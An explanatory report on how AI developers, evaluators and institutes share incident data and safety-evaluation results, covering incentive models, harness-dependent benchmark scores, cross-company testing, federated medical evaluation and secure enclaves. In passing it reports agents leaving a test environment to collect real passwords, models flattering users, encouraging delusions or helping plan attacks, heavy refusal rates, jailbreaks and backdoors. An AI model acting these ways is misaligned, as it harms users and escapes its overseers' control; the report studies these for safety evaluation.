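2. Employees regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. A company that has recorded a rare accident can train its software to avoid it, and a rival without the recording may have to wait for its own accident.

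That advantage can be considerable. Sandhaus and colleagues cite earlier research in which software trained on too few unusual road situations found an average of only 12.8 per cent of the objects in them. A rival that received good examples could close some of the gap without having the accidents or doing the engineering itself.

The companies' datasets also have little in common. *Why companies don't share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025) quotes Sandhaus as surprised that everyone had a "niche, homegrown data set". Even if a company decided to share its files, a rival might therefore struggle to use them.

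Legal requirements have made self-driving car companies share some information, but not the most useful kind. According to Kelley, American and European rules require facts such as the month of the crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. These facts rarely show why a car failed to stop for a person who ran into the road. Companies share little beyond the required minimum, so California's short AI incident form could also miss the most useful information.

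The researchers think companies could make safety knowledge public while keeping their engineering private. A company might describe an accident without releasing the raw video, which reveals details of its system. It could also turn the accident into a test for all companies, for example with pedestrians coming from one side and vehicles from the other. Universities could act as intermediaries and hold more sensitive data, and a federal agency could build a virtual city in which every company's software would have to drive.

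These are the researchers' proposals, and no company has committed to them. Qian Yang, one of the researchers, expects companies to contribute situations to the virtual city that their own cars have probably already passed. Companies would have a good incentive to do this, because it would make the virtual city harder for rivals. But they would also have a strong reason to withhold the situations their own cars still fail, which would be the most urgent to share.

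Twelve interviews can show that these attitudes exist in the industry but not how common they are. Employees who handle data may know little about why executives or lawyers refuse to release it, so the study could easily understate the fear of lawsuits. People willing to talk to researchers may also be more open to sharing data than their colleagues.

The findings probably apply fairly well to AI agents, since an agent's log can reveal the instructions and filters around the model, just as a crash recording reveals a car's sensors. But the text of a jailbreak contains almost nothing about how a company built its model, so the company loses much less by sharing it.

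### Five firms and a bad incentive

In 2021, Avin and colleagues described incident sharing as a collective action problem. If a developer publishes its failures, only its own reputation suffers, and it can't trust its competitors to publish theirs.

Five firms each decide whether to share their incident data. A firm that shares loses 3 through staff time, bad publicity and reduced competitive advantage, and gives each of the other four firms a benefit of 1. If all five share, each receives 4 from the others and loses 3, so each gains 1. If nobody shares, each gets 0. Every firm would therefore prefer that all five share than that none do.

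But each firm does better by withholding, whatever the others do. If *k* other firms share, a firm gets *k* − 3 by sharing and *k* by withholding. The table also shows what happens if a new tool reduces what a firm loses by sharing from 3 to 1.

| Other firms that share | Firm shares at cost 3 | Firm shares at cost 1 | Firm withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
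| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

With the cheaper tool, each firm would gain 3 instead of 1 if all shared. Yet a firm still does better by withholding in every row, though the difference falls from 3 to 1. A selfish firm will not share as long as sharing costs it anything and brings it nothing extra in return. Sandhaus and colleagues similarly concluded from their interviews that the lack of a reason to share mattered more than the practical difficulty of sharing.

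A given tool may reduce only part of what a company loses by sharing. If staff time accounts for 1 of the 3 units lost and the advantage handed to rivals accounts for the other 2, better software for formatting reports can save at most 1.

Sharing sometimes benefits the firm that does it, because a disaster at one AI company can frighten everybody's customers and lead to stricter rules for all. Suppose that preventing a rival's disaster is worth 2 to the firm that sends the warning, and that it loses 1 by sharing. It now gains 1 overall, and will share without any rule. This may explain why the Forum's members could agree to exchange jailbreaks, which often work on several companies' models and do little harm to the firm that shares them. Sharing the internal details of an embarrassing accident harms the firm far more.

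### Reciprocity and obligation

Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive information can give firms a reason to share. A firm that withholds gets 0. If the other four share, the fifth gains 4 from their information and loses 3 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 1, so it joins. The arrangement is fragile because if one firm leaves, the remaining four each gain 3 and lose 3, and have no reason to continue.

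Lowering the cost of sharing to 1 helps a great deal. Each member then gains 1 in a club of three firms and 3 in a club of five, so a club could start small and survive a member leaving. Somebody still has to organise the start, because a firm that shares alone loses money at either cost.

Firms can also enforce reciprocity over time. Suppose all five share every quarter and agree to stop permanently if any of them withholds. If sharing costs each firm 3, a firm that withholds gains an extra 3 in that quarter and then loses 1 in every later quarter, so a firm that cares only about the next two quarters will withhold. If sharing costs 1, withholding gains it 1 and then loses it 3 in every later quarter, so even a fairly impatient firm will keep sharing.

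Reciprocity depends on members noticing when another member withholds information, so it works best for information that rivals would probably discover anyway. Google DeepMind belongs to the Forum, but Google did not publicly disclose Gemini's three hacks for nearly two months. If Google had told the other members nothing, they would have had little way to know. A member can share its minor jailbreaks and stay in good standing while keeping its worst incidents to itself.

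A legal obligation replaces the threat of exclusion with a penalty. A company then does better by sharing if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) is larger than the cost of sharing. If regulators discover one in four hidden incidents, the fine must exceed 12 when sharing costs 3, but only 4 when it costs 1. Lowering the cost of sharing therefore lets a government achieve the same result with a smaller fine.

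If regulators discover only one in forty cases, the fine has to exceed 120 and 40. Lawmakers rarely approve penalties that large for a late form, so better detection may work better than a higher fine. Outsiders such as Cable and colleagues, who found agents' traces in public records, raise the chance of discovery without a change in the law.

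## Sharing the results of safety evaluations

An evaluation score depends on many of the tester's choices. A developer can therefore share an accurate score that regulators and rivals cannot interpret because they don't know how the test worked. This barrier is technical, and it remains even if the developer has no commercial or legal reason to withhold anything.

### From a single score to the model itself

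In the first section's invented example, a model scored 61 per cent on an institute's questions about a virus, against 48 for specialists. Somebody who receives only these scores can't tell how they were calculated. The model had ten attempts per question, so 61 per cent could be the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of questions it answered correctly at least once. A model with a one-in-five chance of answering correctly on each attempt would score 20 per cent by the first measure and about 89 per cent by the second.

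Each row of the table adds something to what the receiver already has.

| The receiver also gets | What the receiver can now check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Whether it exceeds an agreed limit | What it counts |
| Notes on method and settings | Whether it is comparable with other scores | Whether the questions were any good |
| The test questions | Whether they test dangerous skills or textbook knowledge | Whether the grading was right |
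| Full transcripts | Whether the model failed or refused, and whether the grader made mistakes | Whether the tester left out other runs |
| Access to the model | Whether the result holds up in a new test | Depends on the depth of access |

In the example, the institute reports in its notes on method that it dropped 14 faulty questions out of 300. A receiver can work out that counting all 14 as failures would lower the score from 61 to 58 per cent, so dropping them hardly matters.

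*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each word, and may let evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model's internal calculations.

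According to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), evaluators need only black-box access to try to provoke forbidden answers, but finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, can require grey-box access. Grey-box access also puts trade secrets at risk. For example, word probabilities give evaluators a more precise result from fewer attempts, but evaluators can also use them to work out details of the model's design.

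### What outside evaluators get

In practice, evaluators get far less than full access. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public reports and found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including AISI, had a week or less with the model before its release in 2025. The EU's Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times as long.

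Evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests. They have no time to design new ones, adapt old ones to the model or repeat a test that went wrong, so they may miss a dangerous ability that a longer test would have found. If evaluators have more time, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one they tested.

The information that evaluators receive also varies widely. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could not check this without seeing those results. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes much more, including several versions of their safety filters and lists of known weaknesses. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received white-box access to a closed model. Their survey relies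 on public documents, so some evaluators may have had more access under confidentiality agreements.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another on the same benchmark, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that humans can solve.

The difference came from the harness, the software that presents each game to the model, carries out its moves and determines what information it retains. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

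| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Both scores are correct, but a receiver cannot sensibly combine them. Their average, about 81 per cent, does not correspond to any test that was run. The receiver also cannot convert one score into the other, because the Provider Adapter multiplied the score by 1.6 at maximum effort and by 5.6 at low effort.

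Readers still compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the 99.9 per cent spread alongside the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

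OpenAI had complained about the harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff members, showed that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. It recommended that evaluators use these settings because they match how customers use the models.

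OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its advice makes sense for tests of dangerous abilities. An attacker will use whatever set-up works best, so a regulator needs to know the highest score a model can reach. To compare companies, the regulator also needs scores from the same harness for all of them. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. However, ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so the higher score comes with a less complete record.

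### What a record must contain

The problem long predates Astra. Testers reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 per cent for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, because they used different harnesses. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for a common record format. It also reports how often, on average across 31 reporting formats, existing results include the necessary details.

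| A comparable record needs | Why | How often it is there |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Otherwise nobody knows what the score describes; the exact version matters too | 100% |
| The measure used | 0.31 is good if it counts toxic answers and poor if it counts working programs | 77% |
| The sample size behind the error margin | Small differences may be chance | 30% |
| The service running the model | The same model can answer differently on another company's servers | 27% |
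| Temperature (how much randomness the model uses) | It can change the score substantially | 23% |
| The maximum length of an answer | The model may run out of space before it finishes | 23% |

Shared results from a safety evaluation also need to include the harness, the reasoning effort, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. A recipient who doesn't know if the safeguards were on could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

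The error margin on an evaluation score is easy to underestimate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. On similar questions, its score could plausibly lie between 74 and 89 per cent. By the same method, a model with 87 correct answers has a range of roughly 79 to 92 per cent. The ranges overlap so much that the second model may be no better.

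### Every Eval Ever and Inspect

Every Eval Ever, a format for evaluation results and a public collection of them, launched in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. By May the collection had more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models. Each record includes who ran the test, whether they work for the developer, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and the results and how to interpret them. It can also link to a separate file with every question and answer.

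Contributors don't have to fill in all this by hand. Many testers already use software that logs their runs, such as Inspect, a free evaluation framework from AISI. Every Eval Ever has a converter that turns Inspect logs into its own format, and converters for two other popular frameworks. If the Inspect log includes individual answers, the converter copies them too.

Individual test answers can reveal errors that the overall score does not show. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen tests on three models and compared the answers with published ones. In one test, the published answers from the Pythia model were blank, and the grader had given each a zero. Their own run produced real answers and low but non-zero scores. Someone who saw only the published score would have concluded that the model could not do the task. In another test, the two runs had used different questions, although both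 followed the same instructions.

A common format solves only part of the problem. Every Eval Ever cannot make developers reveal their settings, and it accepts incomplete records because it would otherwise have to reject most existing results. It works best for tests of a single model on text. It only partly supports tests of several interacting agents, the kind that might have given warning of the July attack on Hugging Face.

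### Reasons to withhold detail

Testers have good reasons not to publish everything. Questions on the internet can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. Testers call this contamination, and can detect some of it by keeping part of the test private. If a model gets 90 per cent of the published questions right but only 60 per cent of equally hard private ones, the published ones were probably in its training data. ISED recommends keeping a large proportion private, because developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

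Some results, such as the correct answers to a test of biological or hacking skills, could help people cause harm. Even scores can be hazardous, and Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked results could point malicious actors towards approaches they had not considered. For tests of dangerous skills, ISED suggests publishing a description of how the testers wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with a few harmless examples.

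Transcripts may also contain personal data. ISED doesn't list this among its reasons for withholding, perhaps because many tests use invented users. But a tester might build a test from real customers' conversations, or an agent might leave its test environment and collect real passwords, as OpenAI's agents did. Other tests are designed to extract personal data. Tlaie and Farrell describe attempts to make a model reproduce records from its training data, and the transcript of a successful attempt would include those records.

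These reasons justify different restrictions. The tester can often redact personal data before sharing a transcript, but redacting the dangerous steps from a biology answer removes what a receiver needs to check the grading. Contamination matters most when the receiver trains models, so a government institute could safely see questions that a developer should not.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

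In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The companies gave each other fairly little secret information. All the models were already public, and each company accessed the other's through the ordinary developer API. But they did switch off or relax some external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. They also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

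*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI's report, by contrast, quotes Claude's reasoning at length. Commercial barriers no longer prevented Anthropic from testing o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, but Anthropic left it out because its testing tools didn't work with the interface the model required.

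The tests found problems in both companies' models:

- **Misuse:** GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. Claude Opus 4 resisted more but not always.
- **Flattery:** Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with excessive agreement, and all of them sometimes encouraged delusional beliefs.
- **Made-up facts:** The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in one kind of test. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.
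- **Jailbreaks:** The Claude models resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini did.

Bowman and colleagues found no model to be severely misaligned, meaning that none showed a strong tendency to act against its developers' or users' interests.

Neither company treats the scores as a precise comparison. In one test, OpenAI tried attacks on Claude that human testers had found by probing OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, but it may have other weaknesses that these attacks missed. In a jailbreak test, an outsider with only the original scores would have misjudged how the models compared, because Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI (2025) accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

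OpenAI learned that its reasoning models performed well in unfamiliar tests, and that Anthropic's criticisms mostly matched problems it was already working on. Anthropic used the exercise to improve its testing tools. OpenAI said that standard testing software would make future exchanges easier. These are modest gains, and both companies had an interest in presenting the exercise as a success. Still, the exchange shows that competitors can test each other's models in a few weeks without revealing unreleased products.

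The arrangement between Anthropic and OpenAI protected their models better than their test questions. Each company sent its questions to the other's servers, so each could in principle have kept the other's tests and trained on them. That risk may be acceptable for tests of flattery, but an institute with 300 questions about a virus would probably be more careful.

### Exchanges among government institutes

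Government institutes have mostly shared methods. Their network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and since renamed NAAIMES, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI lists three joint exercises, the first in November 2024.

In the pilot, members tested the same model and documented their methods to see how the differences affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that members ran the model on two platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, to learn how to make testing tools work together, and helped each other fix faulty code.

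The next exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, on agents, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. By July 2026 the members had agreed on enough to publish a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), with advice on running evaluations, tracking results and finding errors.

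Methods are easier to share than results because they reveal little about any company. Thurnherr proposed in 2025 that the British and American institutes share testing standards, software and definitions of incidents by default. The institutes would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and the results for released models. They would normally withhold results for unreleased models from the full network, though they might share them with individual allies.

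She reasons that a leak could help a company's competitors, and that the company might then stop cooperating with the institute. This is a serious risk where an institute depends on voluntary access. But guarding against it also means that Kenya's institute, for example, might hear of a dangerous ability only after people in Kenya could use the model.

American participation matters especially because many frontier developers are American. The American centre isn't on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises, but it hosted network members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations. NIST (2026) reported that a preliminary consensus emerged.

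### Selective disclosure and weak results

ISED's post, part of a series by network members, gives the clearest public advice on how much to disclose. It recommends that evaluators be open by default and state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. They should then adjust the level of detail for each of three audiences.

For the virus test, the public would get the score, the error margin and a general description of the questions. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, could also see sensitive questions and answers under controls. The developer would get detailed findings about its model's weaknesses so that it can fix them. But if these findings include the exact questions the model answered dangerously, the developer can train the model to refuse them, and the next test may then show an improvement that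 does not extend to other questions.

A more general objection is that selective disclosure lets evaluators hide unfavourable results. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 range from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent, depending on the settings. If ARC-AGI-3 had tested hacking skills, a developer could have made its model look safe by publishing only the lowest score, without saying anything false. Charnock and colleagues mention a related practice, in which companies report results only with safeguards on, so a model can look harmless even if it would be dangerous once somebody got around them.

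If a test's content is dangerous, evaluators have good reason to keep its questions and transcripts private, but seldom to hide how many tests they ran, which settings they used or that they left something out. They could publish a complete list of their tests with a reason for each omission. The EvalEval Coalition does something similar in its Evaluation Cards, summaries that show undisclosed fields next to disclosed ones. It regards a lack of disclosure about a safety benchmark as informative.

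Such a list helps only if it is complete, and a developer can leave out tests with embarrassing results. Medicine has a partial remedy. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. AI developers could similarly tell a government institute which tests they plan to run, and the institute could later ask for any missing results.

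The institute could also inspect the full transcripts and confirm that the published summary is fair. The developer would have to trust the institute with the model's answers, and outside testers would have to trust it with their questions, unless they used a set-up in which neither side reveals its material.

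## Federated evaluation in medicine: sending the model to the data

Some hospitals already use half of such a set-up, called federated evaluation. Developers of medical AI send their models to the hospitals, which test them on patients' scans and return only the scores. The scans stay at the hospital, but the developer still has to hand over the model.

Sending scans to the developer is often a bad deal for the hospital. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, explain that the hospital has to pay for preparing the data and is responsible for any leak, while the developer may take most of the profit. Negotiating the contract alone can take several months. Their platform, MedPerf, lets hospitals test medical AI without moving patient data. MLCommons, a non-profit association of engineers and academics, designed it.

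### A test run, step by step

Suppose a group of doctors wants to know how well AI models outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The models, the data-preparation code and the scoring code are each sent in a container, a software package with everything a program needs to run on someone else's computer.

1. A benchmark committee defines the test. Its members may be clinicians, regulators or patient representatives. They decide which patients to include, how doctors should label the scans and how to score the models. They then supply three containers: one prepares the data, one holds an example model and one calculates the scores. A MedPerf administrator approves the test.
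2. Each developer packs a trained model into a container with a single function, which takes in prepared scans and returns predictions. The developer uploads it to an online registry and asks to join. If the model passes a compatibility test, the committee decides whether to admit it.
3. Each hospital runs the preparation container, which converts its scans to the common format and checks for damaged files. The hospital's doctors label the tumours. With the hospital's consent, MedPerf sends summary statistics about the dataset to a central server. The committee then decides whether to admit the dataset.
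4. The hospital downloads the models, reviews them for safety and approves the run. Each model makes its predictions on the hospital's own machines, and the scoring container compares them with the doctors' labels.
5. The hospital's staff look at the results file and decide whether to upload it. The server combines the scores from all hospitals, and the committee's rules determine who sees them.

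The scans, the labels and the individual predictions stay at the hospital. The hospital can also disconnect the computer from the internet during the run, so that data can leave only through the results file. A person can check that file fairly easily if it contains only a few numbers.

Federated learning, in which hospitals jointly train a model, offers less protection than federated evaluation. Each hospital sends back an updated model, and Karargyris and colleagues point out that evaluation scores generally contain far less information than these updates.

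The steps take a lot of staff time. FeTS, a brain tumour project that uses MedPerf, tells hospitals to allow five to six minutes per record for a compatibility test, or about ten hours for 100 records. Hospitals also store their data in different ways. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) criticises MedPerf for leaving each committee to write its own preparation software instead of providing a complete translation between formats.

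### Combining scores from several hospitals

To find the share of all cases that a model got right, the server weights each hospital's score by its number of cases. If hospital 1 has *n*₁ cases and a score of *s*₁, and so on up to hospital *K*, the formula is:

overall score = (*n*₁*s*₁ + *n*₂*s*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*s*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

For example, if a model gets 90 per cent of 1,000 cases right at one hospital and 60 per cent of 100 cases right at another, it gets 900 + 60 = 960 of the 1,100 cases right, or 87.3 per cent. The plain average of the two scores, 75 per cent, would mislead anyone who took it for the share of patients the model got right.

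The plain average instead measures how well the model does at a typical hospital. But neither figure shows that the model fails four patients in ten at the smaller hospital, so the committee should also publish the separate scores. The gap between them is too large to be chance, even with only 100 cases.

Some measures cannot be rebuilt from each hospital's own result.

| Measure | What each hospital returns | Can the server find the exact overall value? |
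|---|---|---|
| Share of cases correct | Number correct, number of cases | Yes |
| Share of tumours found | Number found, number of tumours | Yes |
| Average score | Sum of scores, number of cases | Yes |
| Standard deviation (how widely scores vary) | Sum of scores, sum of squared scores, number of cases | Yes |
| Median score | Its own median | No |
| Area under the pooled ROC curve | Its own area | No |

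The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is one of the most common measures in medical AI. Many models give each patient a suspicion score, and doctors follow up everyone above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients above the threshold against the share of healthy patients above it, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing.

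A pooled curve treats the patients of all hospitals as one group. In this invented example, each hospital has two sick and two healthy patients.

| Patients | Scores of the sick | Scores of the healthy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1 |
| Hospital B | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 |

Of the 16 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the model ranks four wrongly, because both sick patients at B score lower than both healthy patients at A. The pooled area is therefore 12/16, or 0.75. If B's patients had the same scores as A's, both hospitals would still report an area of 1, but the pooled area would also be 1. So no formula can recover the pooled area from the two reports. Half of the pairs include patients from different hospitals, and neither hospital can compare those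 patients on its own.

With a threshold of 0.55, doctors would follow up every patient at hospital A and none at hospital B, even though both hospitals had reported perfect results.

The committee could instead ask each hospital how many sick and healthy patients fall into each tenth of the scale. That would give a good approximation, but it would reveal more about the patients. At a small hospital, a count of one might describe someone colleagues could identify, unless the hospitals used secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of all the hospitals' counts.

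### The tumour challenge

MedPerf's main trial was the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours on scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the challenge evaluated 41 models on 2,625 cases from 32 institutions on six continents. Eight of the institutions had supplied test data for an earlier competition, and 24 were new. Only five of the models were new, and the rest came from the earlier competition.

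The main metric was the Dice score, which measures how much the model's outline overlaps with the doctors'. It is twice the area that both marked, divided by the sum of the two marked areas. If the doctors mark 100 points as tumour, the model marks 80 and they agree on 72, the score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 0.8. Specialists who outline the same tumour score about 0.83 against each other.

The best model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions but noticeably lower at several, and the model failed on individual scans even at institutions where it usually did well. The top models scored about the same at any given institution, but their scores varied much more from one institution to the next. A hospital would therefore learn more from testing one good model on its own patients than from a ranking of good models. Zenk and colleagues conclude that the models may not be robust enough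 for widespread use unless they are adapted to each institution.

Models also failed at institutions whose other patients had been in the training data, so unfamiliar hospitals did not fully explain the failures. The organisers could not investigate much further, because the scans and predictions needed to explain a failure often stayed with their owners. They inspected bad results only among the cases they held centrally, where models had mistaken signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour and had missed small growths separate from the main one.

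Most of the practical trouble came from differences between the institutions' computers:

- Setting up the software at all the sites took several weeks. The organisers helped remotely, mostly through log files, emails and video calls, and slow communication held them up more than anything else.
- Some IT departments did not allow Docker, the container software that entrants had used, so the organisers converted the entries to another format.
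- Five institutions could run only some of the models, because older entries did not work with their graphics processors. The organisers left four institutions out of the ranking.

Computing time was a smaller problem. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

The ranking gave every institution equal weight so that the ones with many patients would not decide the winner. The challenge has continued on a smaller scale. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* reports that the 2024 edition evaluated six teams.

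### Mistakes that stay inside the hospital

Federated evaluation relies on labels that outsiders can't see. If a hospital mislabels ten scans out of 100, a perfect model scores 90 per cent there, and the committee may conclude that the model has a weakness. Labelling errors can also make a model's score higher than it should be, if the model makes the same mistakes as the hospital's doctors.

The tumour challenge shows how common wrong labels can be. After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share the labels of 1,201 patients with the organisers. One organiser looked through them and found major errors in 125, or about one in ten. Some outlines were empty or drawn badly, and some scans were duplicates. In 43 cases, the annotators had marked blood as tumour.

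Removing the 125 cases did not change the results significantly. Zenk and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained some of the same mistakes, which the models then learned to repeat. The check covered fewer than half of the test cases, and it was possible only because those institutions shared material that federated evaluation would have kept on site.

The new institutions' labeling method may also have raised the scores. Their specialists corrected outlines drawn by older models instead of starting from a blank scan. This saves a lot of work, but a busy specialist may leave a doubtful line where the software put it, and a new model of a similar design would then get credit for drawing the same line. This is one reason a median above 0.9 doesn't prove that the models outperform doctors.

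A hospital can find some of the labelling errors without showing anyone its scans. Zenk and colleagues sorted cases by how well the labels agreed with a strong model's predictions. The fifth of cases with the lowest agreement contained 54 per cent of the major errors. A committee could ask every hospital to recheck its lowest fifth before the test begins, although this would miss errors that the model also makes.

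### Secret test questions at NIST

A government institute with secret test questions is in much the same position as a hospital with scans. It could keep the questions secret by running developers' models on its own machines.

NIST (2026) has begun to build a testbed for this purpose, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the results, including each model's name and the uncertainty of its score.

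In the NIST testbed, the data's owner hands the data over to NIST, so the evaluation is not federated. Everybody has to trust this single host, which replaces many separate ones. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency will protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not classified.

The testbed is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tests, which cover the control of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons), errors in genetic data, and emergencies in video images. None of them is about dangerous abilities. In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one model, an unnamed example. On the genetic test it had an average error rate of 56 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. NIST eventually wants the testbed to include hundreds of tests and the leading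 industry models.

NIST posts the results of every system submitted, so a developer can't enter a model and then hide a bad score. Posting every result would leave less room for selective disclosure. However, submission is voluntary, and a public table would be a poor place for results from a biological weapons test.

### Why frontier developers won't send their weights

The greatest obstacle to copying MedPerf's approach is that the developer has to send the model to whoever holds the data. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying, study it, and train it to ignore its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

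Sending the model to many test holders increases the risk of theft. If each of 32 sites has an independent 1 per cent chance of having its copy stolen, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.99³², or more than one in four. A developer would hardly accept that risk for a frontier model, though it might for a tumour model, which is worth far less to a thief and can do little harm. Many test holders also could not run a frontier model, since the largest ones need far more than a single graphics processor.

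Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge that sending models to test sites creates its own risk. In 2023 they listed model protection as still in development and proposed standard terms that would forbid hospitals from reverse-engineering a model. Such terms may be enough between a hospital and a medical software company, but they would not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the hospital's network.

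Developers can avoid sending out a model's weights by giving testers access over the internet, but then the test data has to go to the developer. MedPerf plans to support such models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, through a container that sends each case to the company's servers. Patient data would then leave the hospital, under a promise that the service complies with privacy law.

*MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese test of medical AI, works in a similar way. The platform sends randomly chosen questions to a model on its developer's servers, or lets the developer download them and upload the model's answers. The platform keeps the correct answers and limits how often a developer can submit. This makes cheating harder, though a developer can still collect the questions and have experts answer them. This arrangement would also be unsuitable for the dangerous questions in the virus test.

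MedPerf's approach could work today for models with published weights. An institute can download such a model and run secret questions on its own machines, without asking the developer or revealing anything to it. The approach does not help with closed models, or with any model before release, when a warning would be most useful.

Even if a developer were willing to send its weights, a score alone would still be hard to check, as in the tumour challenge. The institute and the developer would therefore have to agree beforehand on which transcripts someone may read, and where.

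*Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that since August, MedPerf has been able to run in sealed hardware on Google's cloud, which is supposed to keep both the patient data and the model's code hidden. Executive Gov reports that NIST's AI centre, CAISI, is working with the non-profit OpenMined on tests for cases where the owners cannot share their data, models or questions.

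## An evaluation inside sealed hardware: Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined

In 2024, OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI to try out sealed hardware for testing language models. They put a model from one organisation and test questions from the other in a secure enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of its kind between two organisations.

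The pilot was a rehearsal of the procedure, with nothing secret in the enclave. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced AISI's confidential questions.

### From the chip upwards

An institute that sends its virus questions to a rented computer has two worries about the computer's owner. The owner could read the questions, or could run some other program and send back false results. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an enclave deals with both:

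1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Somebody who copied the memory would get scrambled data.
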